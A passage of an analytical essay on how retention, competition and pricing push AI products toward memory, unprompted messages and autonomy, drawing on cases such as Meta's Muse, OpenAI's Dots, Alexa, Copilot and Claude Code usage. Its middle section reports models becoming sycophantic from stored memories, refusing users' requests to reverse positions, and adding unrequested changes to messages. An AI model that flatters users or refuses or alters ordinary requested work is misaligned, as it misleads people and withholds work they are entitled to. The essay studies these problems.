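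An exported list leaves out the character's manner, which many of the people who protested over GPT-4o missed. Some firms also start with context that no rival can copy from a chat. Meta's Muse, an AI agent launched in September 2026, connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles, according to *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). A user of those services could find it hard to leave Muse almost from the first day.

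### Meta's chatbots that write first

An unprompted message can reach a person who left the app days ago, while the clinging replies to goodbyes work only on someone still using it. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for chatbots that people build with Meta's AI Studio. The bots would message users first and refer to their earlier conversations. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the stated purpose of the work, known as "Project Omni", was to "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". In one example, a bot called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" says it hopes the user is having "a harmonious day", asks about new soundtracks and offers ideas for the next movie night.

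The guidelines are better evidence of intent than the farewell audit, because somebody had to write retention into them, whereas a model can pick up clingy language from fiction. They aren't conclusive about Meta's priorities, because they came from Alignerr, a firm Meta used to train the bots, and they also mention value for users. It isn't clear from the reports whether the messages brought anyone back.

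The guidelines also limited the messages. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), a bot could write only to someone who had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it had to stop if the person didn't answer its one follow-up. It also had to avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them. Freelance reviewers checked that messages were friendly and relevant, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*.

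Meta confirmed the test to Business Insider. Its spokesperson stressed that the user had to start the conversation and that a bot would not write again if the user ignored it. The company wouldn't say which of the features were already public.

These rules would prevent the worst pestering, but a firm interested only in retention might choose roughly the same ones. Someone who sent five messages in two weeks is easier to win back than a stranger, and a bot that kept writing after being ignored would probably annoy people into blocking it. A rule designed mainly for the user would require the bot to ask permission before writing. The soundtrack message also fails the task test, since the user had finished whatever they came to do. A message that tickets had gone on sale would pass if the user had asked to hear about them.

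### Clippy and Alexa

Firms tried offering unrequested help long before chatbots could write a convincing message. Microsoft's Office Assistant, best known as a paperclip called Clippy, arrived with Office 97. According to ClickZ's *Microsoft Promoting Office XP's Usability With Web Campaign*, Microsoft wanted it to make the software easier to use and encourage people to use advanced features. Users hated that it appeared while they were busy, for example when writing to a deadline.

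In April 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced that Clippy, its paperclip assistant, would be turned off by default in Office XP because the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful". The company built an advertising campaign around Clippy's reduced role. Office 2007 removed Clippy altogether, according to Tom's Hardware. Microsoft made its money by selling copies of Office, so it had little to lose if people used Clippy less, yet it took four years to change the default.

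Amazon had more to gain from offering help that users hadn't asked for. Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021) describes internal documents in which Amazon expected to lose $5 on each Alexa device in 2021 and to make only $2 on each by 2028. The company hoped to earn the money back when Alexa led people to its other services, and customers who used the speaker only to set timers contributed little to that plan.

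Alexa began following its answers with suggestions that started "By the way". One customer, tired of hearing about birthday gifts, wrote, "Just tell me the temperature." According to a Bloomberg article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Internal Amazon Documents Indicate Limitations in User Exploration of Voice-Controlled Devices*, there was no easy way to turn the suggestions off, though some settings reduced them.

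In some years, 15% to 25% of new customers had stopped using Alexa by their second week, according to the same Bloomberg article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon's Alexa Stalled With Users as Interest Faded, Documents Show*. Amazon called the documents behind the article outdated or inaccurate, according to Tom's Guide's *People quickly grow tired of Alexa, report claims*. It also told Voicebot that the vast majority of customers who register a device are still active a month later.

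Neither figure shows that the suggestions drove people away. Pixel Envy points out that some people may simply not have wanted the speaker they got as a present. The cause could also run the other way, with Amazon adding suggestions because interest was already fading. There was a decent reason for them, too. A voice assistant has no menu, and one internal memo found that new users discovered half the features they would ever use within three hours. (Amazon said that finding dated from 2016 and no longer held.)

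### When an interruption is worth it

Amazon Science's *Alexa gets better at predicting customers' goals* describes an attempt to make Alexa's suggestions more relevant. If a customer asks how long to steep tea, Alexa answers and offers to set a timer for five minutes. An early prototype responded to a request for chicken recipes by offering to play chicken sounds. Amazon therefore added a model that first decides whether to suggest anything, based partly on whether the customer has accepted suggestions before. The software also drops suggestions that perform badly. Amazon reported that engagement rose for some developers' voice apps, but engagement doesn't measure how customers who declined felt about being asked.

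Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose a suggestion saves 30 seconds when the customer wants it and wastes 5 seconds otherwise. If p is the probability that the customer wants it, the suggestion saves time on average only when

30p > 5(1 − p)

which means p must be above one in seven. At p = 5%, a hundred suggestions save 150 seconds and waste 475. A firm that counts only accepted suggestions will see five extra uses and no cost at all.

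In Yang's experiment, people asked an AI assistant for a cancellation letter, and interruptions made them much less likely to send it. When the assistant wrote the letter at once, 88% of people sent it. When it questioned the decision first, between 47% and 60% did. Asking permission didn't prevent the drop. In another group, the assistant asked whether people wanted to hear its view, and 37 of 61 said yes. Only 61% of that whole group sent the letter.

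Some of those interruptions may have been useful. Even in the group whose assistant obeyed, 43% later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, so many had doubts. However, the investment was imaginary, and questioning a major decision is quite different from offering a tea timer. The results support saving unasked advice for choices where a mistake would be serious.

### Briefings, reminders and an uninvited coach

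Newer assistants combine memory with help the user didn't request. Amazon advertises that Alexa+, its generative AI assistant, remembers conversations, summarises the user's day from connected calendars, turns emails into reminders and makes suggestions based on the user's interests. A morning briefing is easy to defend under the choice test if the user asked for it and picked the time. OpenAI moved towards this kind of user control when it replaced Pulse with scheduled tasks.

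Amazon gave customers less say when it began moving Prime members to Alexa+ automatically, as Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* reported in January 2026. Some complained about unsolicited responses and feeling monitored, according to EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust*. Members could switch back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus", which was much easier than turning off the old suggestions, though one user claimed that many ads followed.

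Apple's Workout Buddy, a spoken coach for people who are exercising, was harder to turn off. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes hearing a "relentlessly chirpy" voice at the gym after apparently clicking through a consent screen during a software update. Selland took several workouts to find the off switch, which was inside the Workout app on the watch. The switch applied to only one type of exercise, so turning the coach off for weightlifting left it on for the elliptical machine.

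Selland blames pressure to justify spending on AI by raising engagement. That is a guess about Apple, which may have made the switches separate because someone might want a coach for running but not for yoga. Adding a single switch for everything would have served both people who want to choose by activity and people who want one setting for all of them. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a product can obtain formal consent and still fail the choice test.

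### What memory does to answers

Memory can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested models on two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Overly agreeable answers increased most when the models had a memory profile of the user, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added context was synthetic rather than from the user, so personal knowledge can't be the whole cause.

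Condensing a chat history into notes seems to contribute to sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts, possibly because the software saves a user's mistaken belief but leaves out the chatbot's correction.

The mistake can then carry over into later conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's claim, write it down and rely on the note in a later chat without access to the original discussion. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary sycophancy because the belief can affect the answer even if the user doesn't repeat it.

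The most alarming figures come from Pulipaka's team, who tested 18 models on combinations of memories and questions that a search program had found to make models fail. The median model failed on 97% of the questions about sycophancy and let irrelevant memories affect 53% of its answers on a second set. Everyday failure rates are probably much lower, because these cases were deliberately hard.

Firms may not want memory to make chatbots more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery didn't make people like a chatbot more, so the sycophancy could be an unintended effect that doesn't help retain users.

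A chatbot can also hold users to what they said before. Yang collected public complaints about this, including one about an assistant that cited a user's earlier remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request. Yang also asked six models to write a message that reversed the position taken in the preceding conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. Of the 197 messages the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology. The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce outright refusals, though the tests used one long conversation rather than memory kept over months.

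### The case for memory on by default

Joshi and colleagues want privacy-protective settings by default, and the errors above give firms another reason for caution. Still, there is a good case for turning memory on by default. Many people never change a default, so memory that starts switched off won't reach many of the people it could help, such as those who would benefit if a chatbot remembered an allergy or a disability. Repeating these details in every conversation is tiring, and forgetting to mention one could be dangerous.

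Memory can also help people keep to their own plans. In one of Yang's cases, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. On the outcome test, this assistant may be better than one that forgets the rule.

It also seems possible for memory to be useful without these errors. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether models used memories when they should, and how well the models did was only weakly related to how often they misused memories. GPT-5.2 misused memories least, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using the helpful ones.

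The case for this default is strongest when users can read the notes, delete them and take them to a rival, because the firm then has to keep its customers by being useful. The case is weaker for unprompted messages, because anyone who wants a morning briefing can ask for it, while people may not realise what a chatbot could do with a memory until they have tried one.

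## How competition, investors and pricing push products to act on their own

Memory and unprompted messages help a firm keep its existing users. To win new ones, it has to look better than its rivals, and in 2025 and 2026 many software companies tried to do that by selling "agents". This competition mostly affects autonomy, which is expensive to supply, so a firm needs a large extra gain (k in the small model) to supply more of it than users need.

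### "Agent" as a selling point

Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell AI agents really did. It accused many of the others of *agent washing*, which means selling ordinary automation or chatbots as AI agents. Gartner's announcement doesn't explain how it counted, so the 130 is probably best read as an expert's guess.

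Agent washing, the practice of selling a product as an agent when it does less on its own than the label promises, would make no sense unless buyers wanted products called agents. A company that pays for an agent and gets a chatbot may still have what its task needs, though at too high a price. But a vendor can also meet the demand for agents by adding real autonomy to its product, and honest vendors have to do so because they won't mislabel the old one. The buyers' optimism then works like k, as it did with the media players.

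Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said that many uses sold as agentic "don't require agentic implementations". She recommended agents for decisions, automation for routine work and assistants for looking things up. Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. That forecast still has a year to run, and companies also abandon many software projects that don't involve AI. In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that a third of business applications would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024.

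Verma complained in June 2025 that models weren't mature enough, and they have improved a great deal since. But the labelling problem remained in May 2026, when Gartner (2026) warned of agent washing in supply chain planning software. It said vendors promising full autonomy before 2027 were overstating what was possible. It still thought ordinary automation suited simple, repetitive tasks.

Investors add to the pressure. Salesforce and Oracle put billions into agents in the hope of raising their profit margins, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025). Start-ups also need to appeal to investors, and Stanford researchers found many of them building agents for tasks that workers didn't especially want to hand over. In an extreme case, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud in April 2025. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by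 claiming that the app's AI completed purchases by itself, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, alleging among other things that it had falsely claimed its phone agent could replace human staff.

Cases like these make it riskier for firms to lie about how autonomous their products are, but they don't discourage making products more autonomous. A firm worried about being sued could respond by building the agent it has already advertised.

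### One invoice question, three ways to charge

Sellers of AI software usually charge in one of three ways. *Per-seat* pricing is a flat fee for each user. *Per-token* pricing depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Under *per-outcome* pricing, the customer pays only when the software finishes the job.

Suppose a customer asks why an invoice is $40 too high. The simplest software gives the model 3,000 tokens containing the question and the invoice, and the model writes a 500-token answer. An agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and then looks things up. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300. The agent must also re-read everything so far at every step, though it can do so cheaply from a stored copy called a cache.

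Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens for input, $20 for output, $5 for saving text to the cache and $0.20 for re-reading it, according to Vonk's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was due to reach the same input and output prices on 1 December.

The table uses the Opus prices for a vendor that buys tokens from Anthropic and sells the finished service. The vendor's own prices are invented: a 25% markup on tokens, $30 a month for a user who asks 100 questions, or $1 for each question answered. Every version is assumed to find the right answer.

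| | One answer | Agent, 5 steps | Agent, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text read | 1.2¢ | 9.0¢ | 24.0¢ |
| Earlier text re-read | 0¢ | 1.0¢ | 10.6¢ |
| Text written | 1.0¢ | 3.0¢ | 12.0¢ |
| **Vendor's cost** | 2.2¢ | 13.0¢ | 46.6¢ |
| Profit, per token | 0.6¢ | 3.3¢ | 11.7¢ |
| Profit, per seat | 27.8¢ | 17.0¢ | −16.6¢ |
| Profit, per outcome | 97.8¢ | 87.0¢ | 53.4¢ |

The 20-step agent costs 21 times as much as the single answer. Switching to Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5.2 would only double the cost of that answer, based on the prices of $8 and $40 reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The agent's cost rises faster than its number of steps because it has more to re-read each time. A hundred steps would cost $3.78, eight times as much as twenty, and more than half of that would be for re-reading.

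Wasted steps earn the vendor money when it charges per token and cost it money when it charges per seat, so per-seat pricing could even push it to stop too early. Charging per outcome comes closest to the user's interest. Going from 5 steps to 20 costs the vendor 33.6 cents, so at $1 per successful answer the extra steps are profitable only if they raise the success rate by at least about 34 percentage points. In the small model, this scheme makes s large.

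Charging for each success also gives the vendor a reason to define success loosely. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, has charged 99 cents for each resolved conversation, and has counted conversations as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Some of those customers were presumably satisfied, and others gave up.

Token sellers sometimes reduce token use, contrary to what the table suggests. Vonk reports that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task than the model before it, and that Anthropic puts the total saving on typical work at 40%. A firm that only wanted to sell more tokens wouldn't do this. Efficiency can be profitable when customers compare suppliers' bills.

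Flat fees have become harder to sustain. According to The State of Brand, in mid-2026 GitHub was moving its programming assistant to usage-based pricing, and Anthropic was splitting its subscriptions into separate allowances for interactive and automated work. Users who pay by the token can see what an agent costs them, but the seller no longer loses money when the agent takes too many steps.

### Employers who rewarded heavy use

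In a trend known as "tokenmaxxing", some of the largest technology companies encouraged wasted steps for several months in early 2026, even though a buyer that watches its bill should object to them.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that the total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Meta's chief technology officer said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times as productive. "Keep doing it," he told Forbes. "No limit." The leaderboard was unofficial, but Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation of its staff that year.

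At Amazon, employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected managers were watching anyway. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about padding token use just to avoid looking like someone who used too little.

Getting developers to try AI tools was a reasonable aim for these leaderboards. About 30% of software developers trusted AI output little or not at all (Conaway, 2026, *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*), and people who never try a tool can't find out whether it helps. A short push to experiment could pass the outcome test even if much of the early use was wasted. But counting tokens was a poor way to encourage experimentation, because an agent that works aimlessly for an hour scores higher than one that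 finishes in a minute.

Some of the loudest supporters of heavy token use were also selling the technology behind it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). The trend raised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the same report. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were investing heavily in AI, and Roytburg notes that large technology companies were telling investors that customers used their AI chips as fast as the companies could install them. High internal use helps support that claim, much as long conversations helped Character.AI raise money.

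Companies then began limiting AI use as costs rose. A consultant at Bain told the Associated Press, in the report that ABC News carried, that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. Her example was a company spending $200 per developer per month on 20,000 developers, which comes to $4 million a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. Microsoft followed in August after finding that some workers spent $10,000 to $28,000 a month, against a median of $300 (TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*).

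This is decent evidence that business buyers correct their mistakes, in this case within months. But these buyers had an itemised bill and someone whose job was to read it. A household with a flat subscription has neither, and the main harm from an overactive agent may be lost time or attention.

### Copilot as part of the package

A company with a popular product can also add an assistant to it without persuading people to choose one. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to home subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel, and raised the price. In Australia, the Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

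The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in October 2025. It alleged that the company had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning a "Classic" plan that had no Copilot and cost the same as before. Customers saw that plan only after they had started to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds to people who switched to Classic.

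If the regulator's account is right, the arrangement fails the choice test, because people can't pick a plan they don't know about. The price increase would have brought in between A$108 million and A$135 million a year if all 2.7 million customers had stayed and paid it, regardless of how many used Copilot.

Business customers mostly had to buy Copilot separately. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats among about 450 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365, or roughly 3%. Price may partly explain the low share, since the business version had a list price of $30 a month, far more than the increase for Australian households. Still, the figure suggests that the number of people who have Copilot is a poor measure of how many want it.

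Copilot also spread through Windows. In November 2025, the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, wrote that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", and many users answered that they would rather have a reliable one. The following March, Microsoft announced that it would remove unnecessary Copilot buttons, starting with apps such as Notepad, Photos and the Snipping Tool, but the assistant itself stayed in Windows. A Notepad button that offers to rewrite a paragraph has very little autonomy, and users objected to it mostly because it was in the way.

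Competition can also push the other way. In February 2026, Mozilla added a single switch to its Firefox browser that blocks its AI features, including future ones. Vivaldi, a smaller browser, had announced in 2025 that it would leave out chatbots. Both have far fewer users than Google's Chrome, so appealing to people who dislike built-in AI is a sensible way for them to stand out. A firm that already has most of the market gains less from this. Firefox's switch is also a better design than Apple's separate switches for each type of exercise, because someone who wants no AI needs to find only one setting.

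### Dots and Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later. Both companies promoted their products to the public as agents that keep working when nobody is talking to them. (The pharmacy agent Dot in the earlier example is invented and unrelated to OpenAI's product.) Headlines, such as Fried's (2026) *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, presented Dots as an answer to Muse. A rival's launch can affect when a company releases such a product and how it describes it, although three weeks is too short to build one.

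Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Muse can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate for the user, and quotes Mark Zuckerberg as writing that such an agent will "free up time for the things you enjoy".

OpenAI makes a similar promise with more emphasis on work. Sam Altman compared giving a Dot a task to delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When the user is busy, it reads those apps and looks for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a tester whose Dot noticed an invoice he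 had forgotten, prepared it and sent it after he approved.

That example passes the task test easily, and it has a confirmation step in the right place. Dots also have plenty of persona. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. The analyst Benedict Evans complained of "childish anthropomorphism" in the launch video. Dots have persistence too. On its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI promises that a Dot will learn the user's preferences and ways of thinking the longer they work together. That should make the Dot more useful and also harder to leave.

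Meta's agent, Muse, is free for ordinary use, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them make a sale. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people set up Muse in its first six weeks, that a quarter of them use it daily, and that shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200.

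Fees on sales are a form of outcome pricing in which the outcome is a purchase and the seller of the goods pays. If Muse finds that a user's old vacuum cleaner needs only a new filter, Meta earns much less than if Muse orders a new machine. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more than the "several hundreds of dollars" a year that Meta already earns from each American user. At a hypothetical fee of 3%, earning $300 would take $10,000 of purchases, or fifty purchases of $200. Some of these would replace shopping that people already do, so the target doesn't require anyone to buy more, but it gives Meta a reason to prefer an agent that completes the purchase to one that lists options. The early figures don't show that Muse has steered anyone towards buying.

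Dots come with a paid ChatGPT subscription, so OpenAI bears the cost of any extra background work. That cost seems to have limited their availability at first. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman said OpenAI had started with its expensive Pro plan partly because Dots need so much computing. On 2 December, the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge and credited improvements in efficiency, which fits the small model, where agency spreads when c falls.

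OpenAI also used its existing products to spread Dots. It redesigned the ChatGPT mobile app around them for Plus and Pro users. Businesses can try them free until 13 January, after which they will be on by default. The redesign gives users more control by adding a page where they can watch, stop or redirect background work. But after January, the number of businesses with Dots switched on will be as poor a measure of demand as the number of households with Copilot.

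### Makers' advice, and the case that agents simply do more

Anthropic earns money on tokens, but its December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* advised developers to use fewer of them. It recommended finding the simplest solution possible and adding complexity only when needed, which might mean not building an agent at all. According to the guide, a single well-prepared request to the model was usually enough for many applications.

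Models were much weaker then, and an agent that would have got lost after ten steps in 2024 can often finish the job now. In a September 2025 guide to managing what an agent reads, Anthropic expected "do the simplest thing that works" to remain its best advice, but it also expected smarter models to need less hand-built structure and to work with more autonomy. The simplest thing for a developer to build may now be an agent with a few tools, because the alternative is to write out every step in code. That agent can still have more autonomy than the user's task needs.

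Agents may also be spreading because they get more done. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a team of agents did 90% better than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks, while using about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result is plausible for research, where searching in more places turns up more information. A customer with a difficult question might gladly pay for a better answer, and the extra tokens would pass all three tests of need.

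Reviews of Dots point the same way. The journalist Casey Newton let one handle his scheduling, draft emails and help fill out an insurance document, and estimated that it did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his effort, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Ortiz, a sceptic who had rarely found a useful job for an agent, tried a Dot on a whim and was amazed by what it noticed without being asked. Both journalists were in their first weeks with the product, and their enthusiasm may fade, but Newton's estimate is harder to dismiss because it is based on finished work. Almost all of that benefit came from the agent's autonomy and access to his files, and it could presumably have done the same work without the name Kicker or the appearance of a blue cloud.

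## How much autonomy users choose when they can

The journalists Newton and Ortiz enjoyed handing work to a Dot, but their experience with a new product isn't enough to tell how much autonomy most people want. More broadly, almost nobody books an Uber through an AI agent, while many programmers let one work for long stretches without approving each step. The difference probably depends less on the people than on how long the task takes and how easily they can check the result.

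### What workers wanted to hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on a computer. They took the tasks from a US Department of Labor database and chose whole pieces of work, such as a credit analyst's assessment of how risky a loan would be.

Workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted an AI system to do each task for them completely. Before answering, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, and one worker wanted help with the tedious parts of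 the job but "no content creation".

Survey respondents also used the *Human Agency Scale* to rate how people and software should share each task. Higher numbers on this scale mean more human involvement, the reverse of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels.

| Level | Part the human plays | Collaboration needed, as put to workers |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent handles the task alone | None |
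| H2 | Minimal input, for the best results | Limited |
| H3 | Equal partner; the two do better together than either alone | Moderate |
| H4 | Input without which the agent can't succeed | Considerable |
| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the agent can't function | Essential |

Fifty-two AI experts rated the level of human involvement that was feasible at the time. Their ratings matched the workers' choices for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter. H3, the equal partnership, was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

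Shao and colleagues interpret the 47.5% as a preference for human control. That may be right, but workers were asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", so a worker who underestimated the software would also pick a high level. Of the workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI, 45% doubted that it was accurate or reliable, and 23% feared losing their job. Those who doubted its accuracy or reliability might accept more autonomy from a better agent, while those who feared for their jobs might want less.

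To see what start-ups were building, the researchers had a language model match companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks. Of the matches, 41.0% were in areas where workers had little desire for automation. But workers were neutral or negative about 53.9% of the tasks, so if the researchers used the same cut-off for both figures, start-ups picking tasks at random would have chosen unwanted ones more often than these companies did. The number of companies per task also didn't differ significantly between areas. Start-ups therefore seem to have given little weight to what workers wanted, but there is no sign that they preferred unwelcome tasks. Employers usually choose and pay for this kind of software, which may explain how a start-up can ignore workers' wishes and still find customers.

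The survey ended in May 2025, when agents were much less capable, and it asked about hypothetical software with no price. So it is only moderate evidence of how much autonomy users choose when they can. Records of how people used real agents are more recent but cover fewer kinds of work.

### Four Uber rides in a week

According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, three large platforms told investors that they get very few orders from outside agents such as Muse. Uber's finance chief said on 4 November that agents had booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries during the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries. That is about one in 635,000. DoorDash's chief executive put the company's total at "maybe several hundred orders" since the agents had started. Airbnb, which takes nearly half a million bookings a day, called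 its number "very non-material".

Uber's 320 million is a weekly volume, not a quarterly one. The company had 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), or about 312 million a week.

The platforms have a reason to play down outside agents. If people order through Muse, they won't see advertisements for dessert on Uber or DoorDash, and the two companies could become interchangeable suppliers hidden from customers. Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb are also building their own AI tools. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told investors that general-purpose agents weren't the best way to plan a trip, and that Airbnb's own agent would begin to roll out early next year. But misleading investors about the order counts would be risky, so the counts are more trustworthy than the companies' explanations.

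Uber may also have missed some orders placed by agents, because an agent working through a customer's own browser can look like the customer. But even if it missed 99 out of every 100, agents would have placed only about 50,000 orders, or 0.016% of the total.

The products were also new. At Halloween, Muse had been out for less than eight weeks, and Dots, available only on the Pro plan, for about a month. But more than 10 million people had set up Muse. If one in a thousand of them had used it to order from Uber once that week, Uber would have counted 10,000 orders.

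Some of those people may have found that their agent couldn't do the job. Cross (2026), in *DoorDash AI Agent Orders Total Several Hundred*, reports that DoorDash had opened its direct connection for outside AI tools only to early test partners, who used it mainly for corporate lunches, and was still discussing an official connection with Meta. Without such a connection, an agent may work from an old menu and show the wrong price. A platform can reduce demand for agents by limiting these connections, even if it doesn't ban agents, so a low count of agent orders partly reflects how well agents could reach the service.

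Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the median customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food, so an agent could save them very little time. Booking travel takes longer, but Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that 80% of travellers like researching their trips. He has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible, since many people look at photographs of holiday homes for fun.

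The counts are good evidence that few people currently want an outside agent for a job they can finish in under two minutes, but much weaker evidence about autonomy in general. Muse users who ignored Uber used the agent most often for shopping, and comparing expensive products takes longer than ordering a taxi.

People seem happier with help inside the app. Uber Eats customers can upload a photo of a handwritten grocery list, and the software fills their basket. Khosrowshahi said these baskets were about twice the average size, although people who write lists were probably planning a big shop anyway. Cross reports that DoorDash improved an agent for repeat grocery orders by working out in advance what customers would need, which cut the wait from 16 seconds to 2 and raised the share of people who ordered by about 34%. These tools remove the tedious part of a task and are fairly close to a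 minimal-agency design. They are also evidence against assuming that people always want the most autonomous agent, the kind of expectation that misled buyers in the feature fatigue experiments.

### Programmers who stopped approving each step

People have delegated the most to AI agents in software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of all the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

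Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how much autonomy people gave Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so users who wanted more autonomy had to change a setting. The increase is therefore better evidence on the choice test than the number of people who leave a default unchanged. However, people who disliked the tool may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

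Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who has stopped approving every action has to step in when something goes wrong. These users still supervised the work, but at fewer points and on their own initiative.

Reliability also seems to matter. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blogger's summary of the study, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent made fewer mistakes, because they had learned to give better instructions, or both. Anthropic's engineers are also unusually likely to trust their employer's product.

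Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change. A single autonomy level doesn't describe this division well. On the Human Agency Scale, the planning might be H4 and the coding H2.

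Claude took about 10 actions per user message on average. It took about eight when the user kept control of how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning as well. A message from a typical novice in the subject led to five actions, and one from a typical expert led to 12. Most of that gap disappeared after adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. An expert's message then led to roughly 40% more actions than a novice's, with each of the four steps from novice to expert adding about 9%.

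Claude may take more actions for experts because they give clearer instructions, which it can follow for longer without asking. Experts can also judge the result. Anthropic's example is an accountant who can't write Python but can state exactly which rules a program must follow, and who spots the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. Sessions with experts were about twice as likely as those with novices to end in a success that Anthropic could verify, such as a program passing its tests. The study left out sessions that ran without a user present, which probably had the most autonomy.

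Later usage data will be harder to interpret, because several plans now use the automated check by default. A programmer who runs the agent without manual approval today may have chosen to do so or may never have opened the settings.

### When handing over a task saves time

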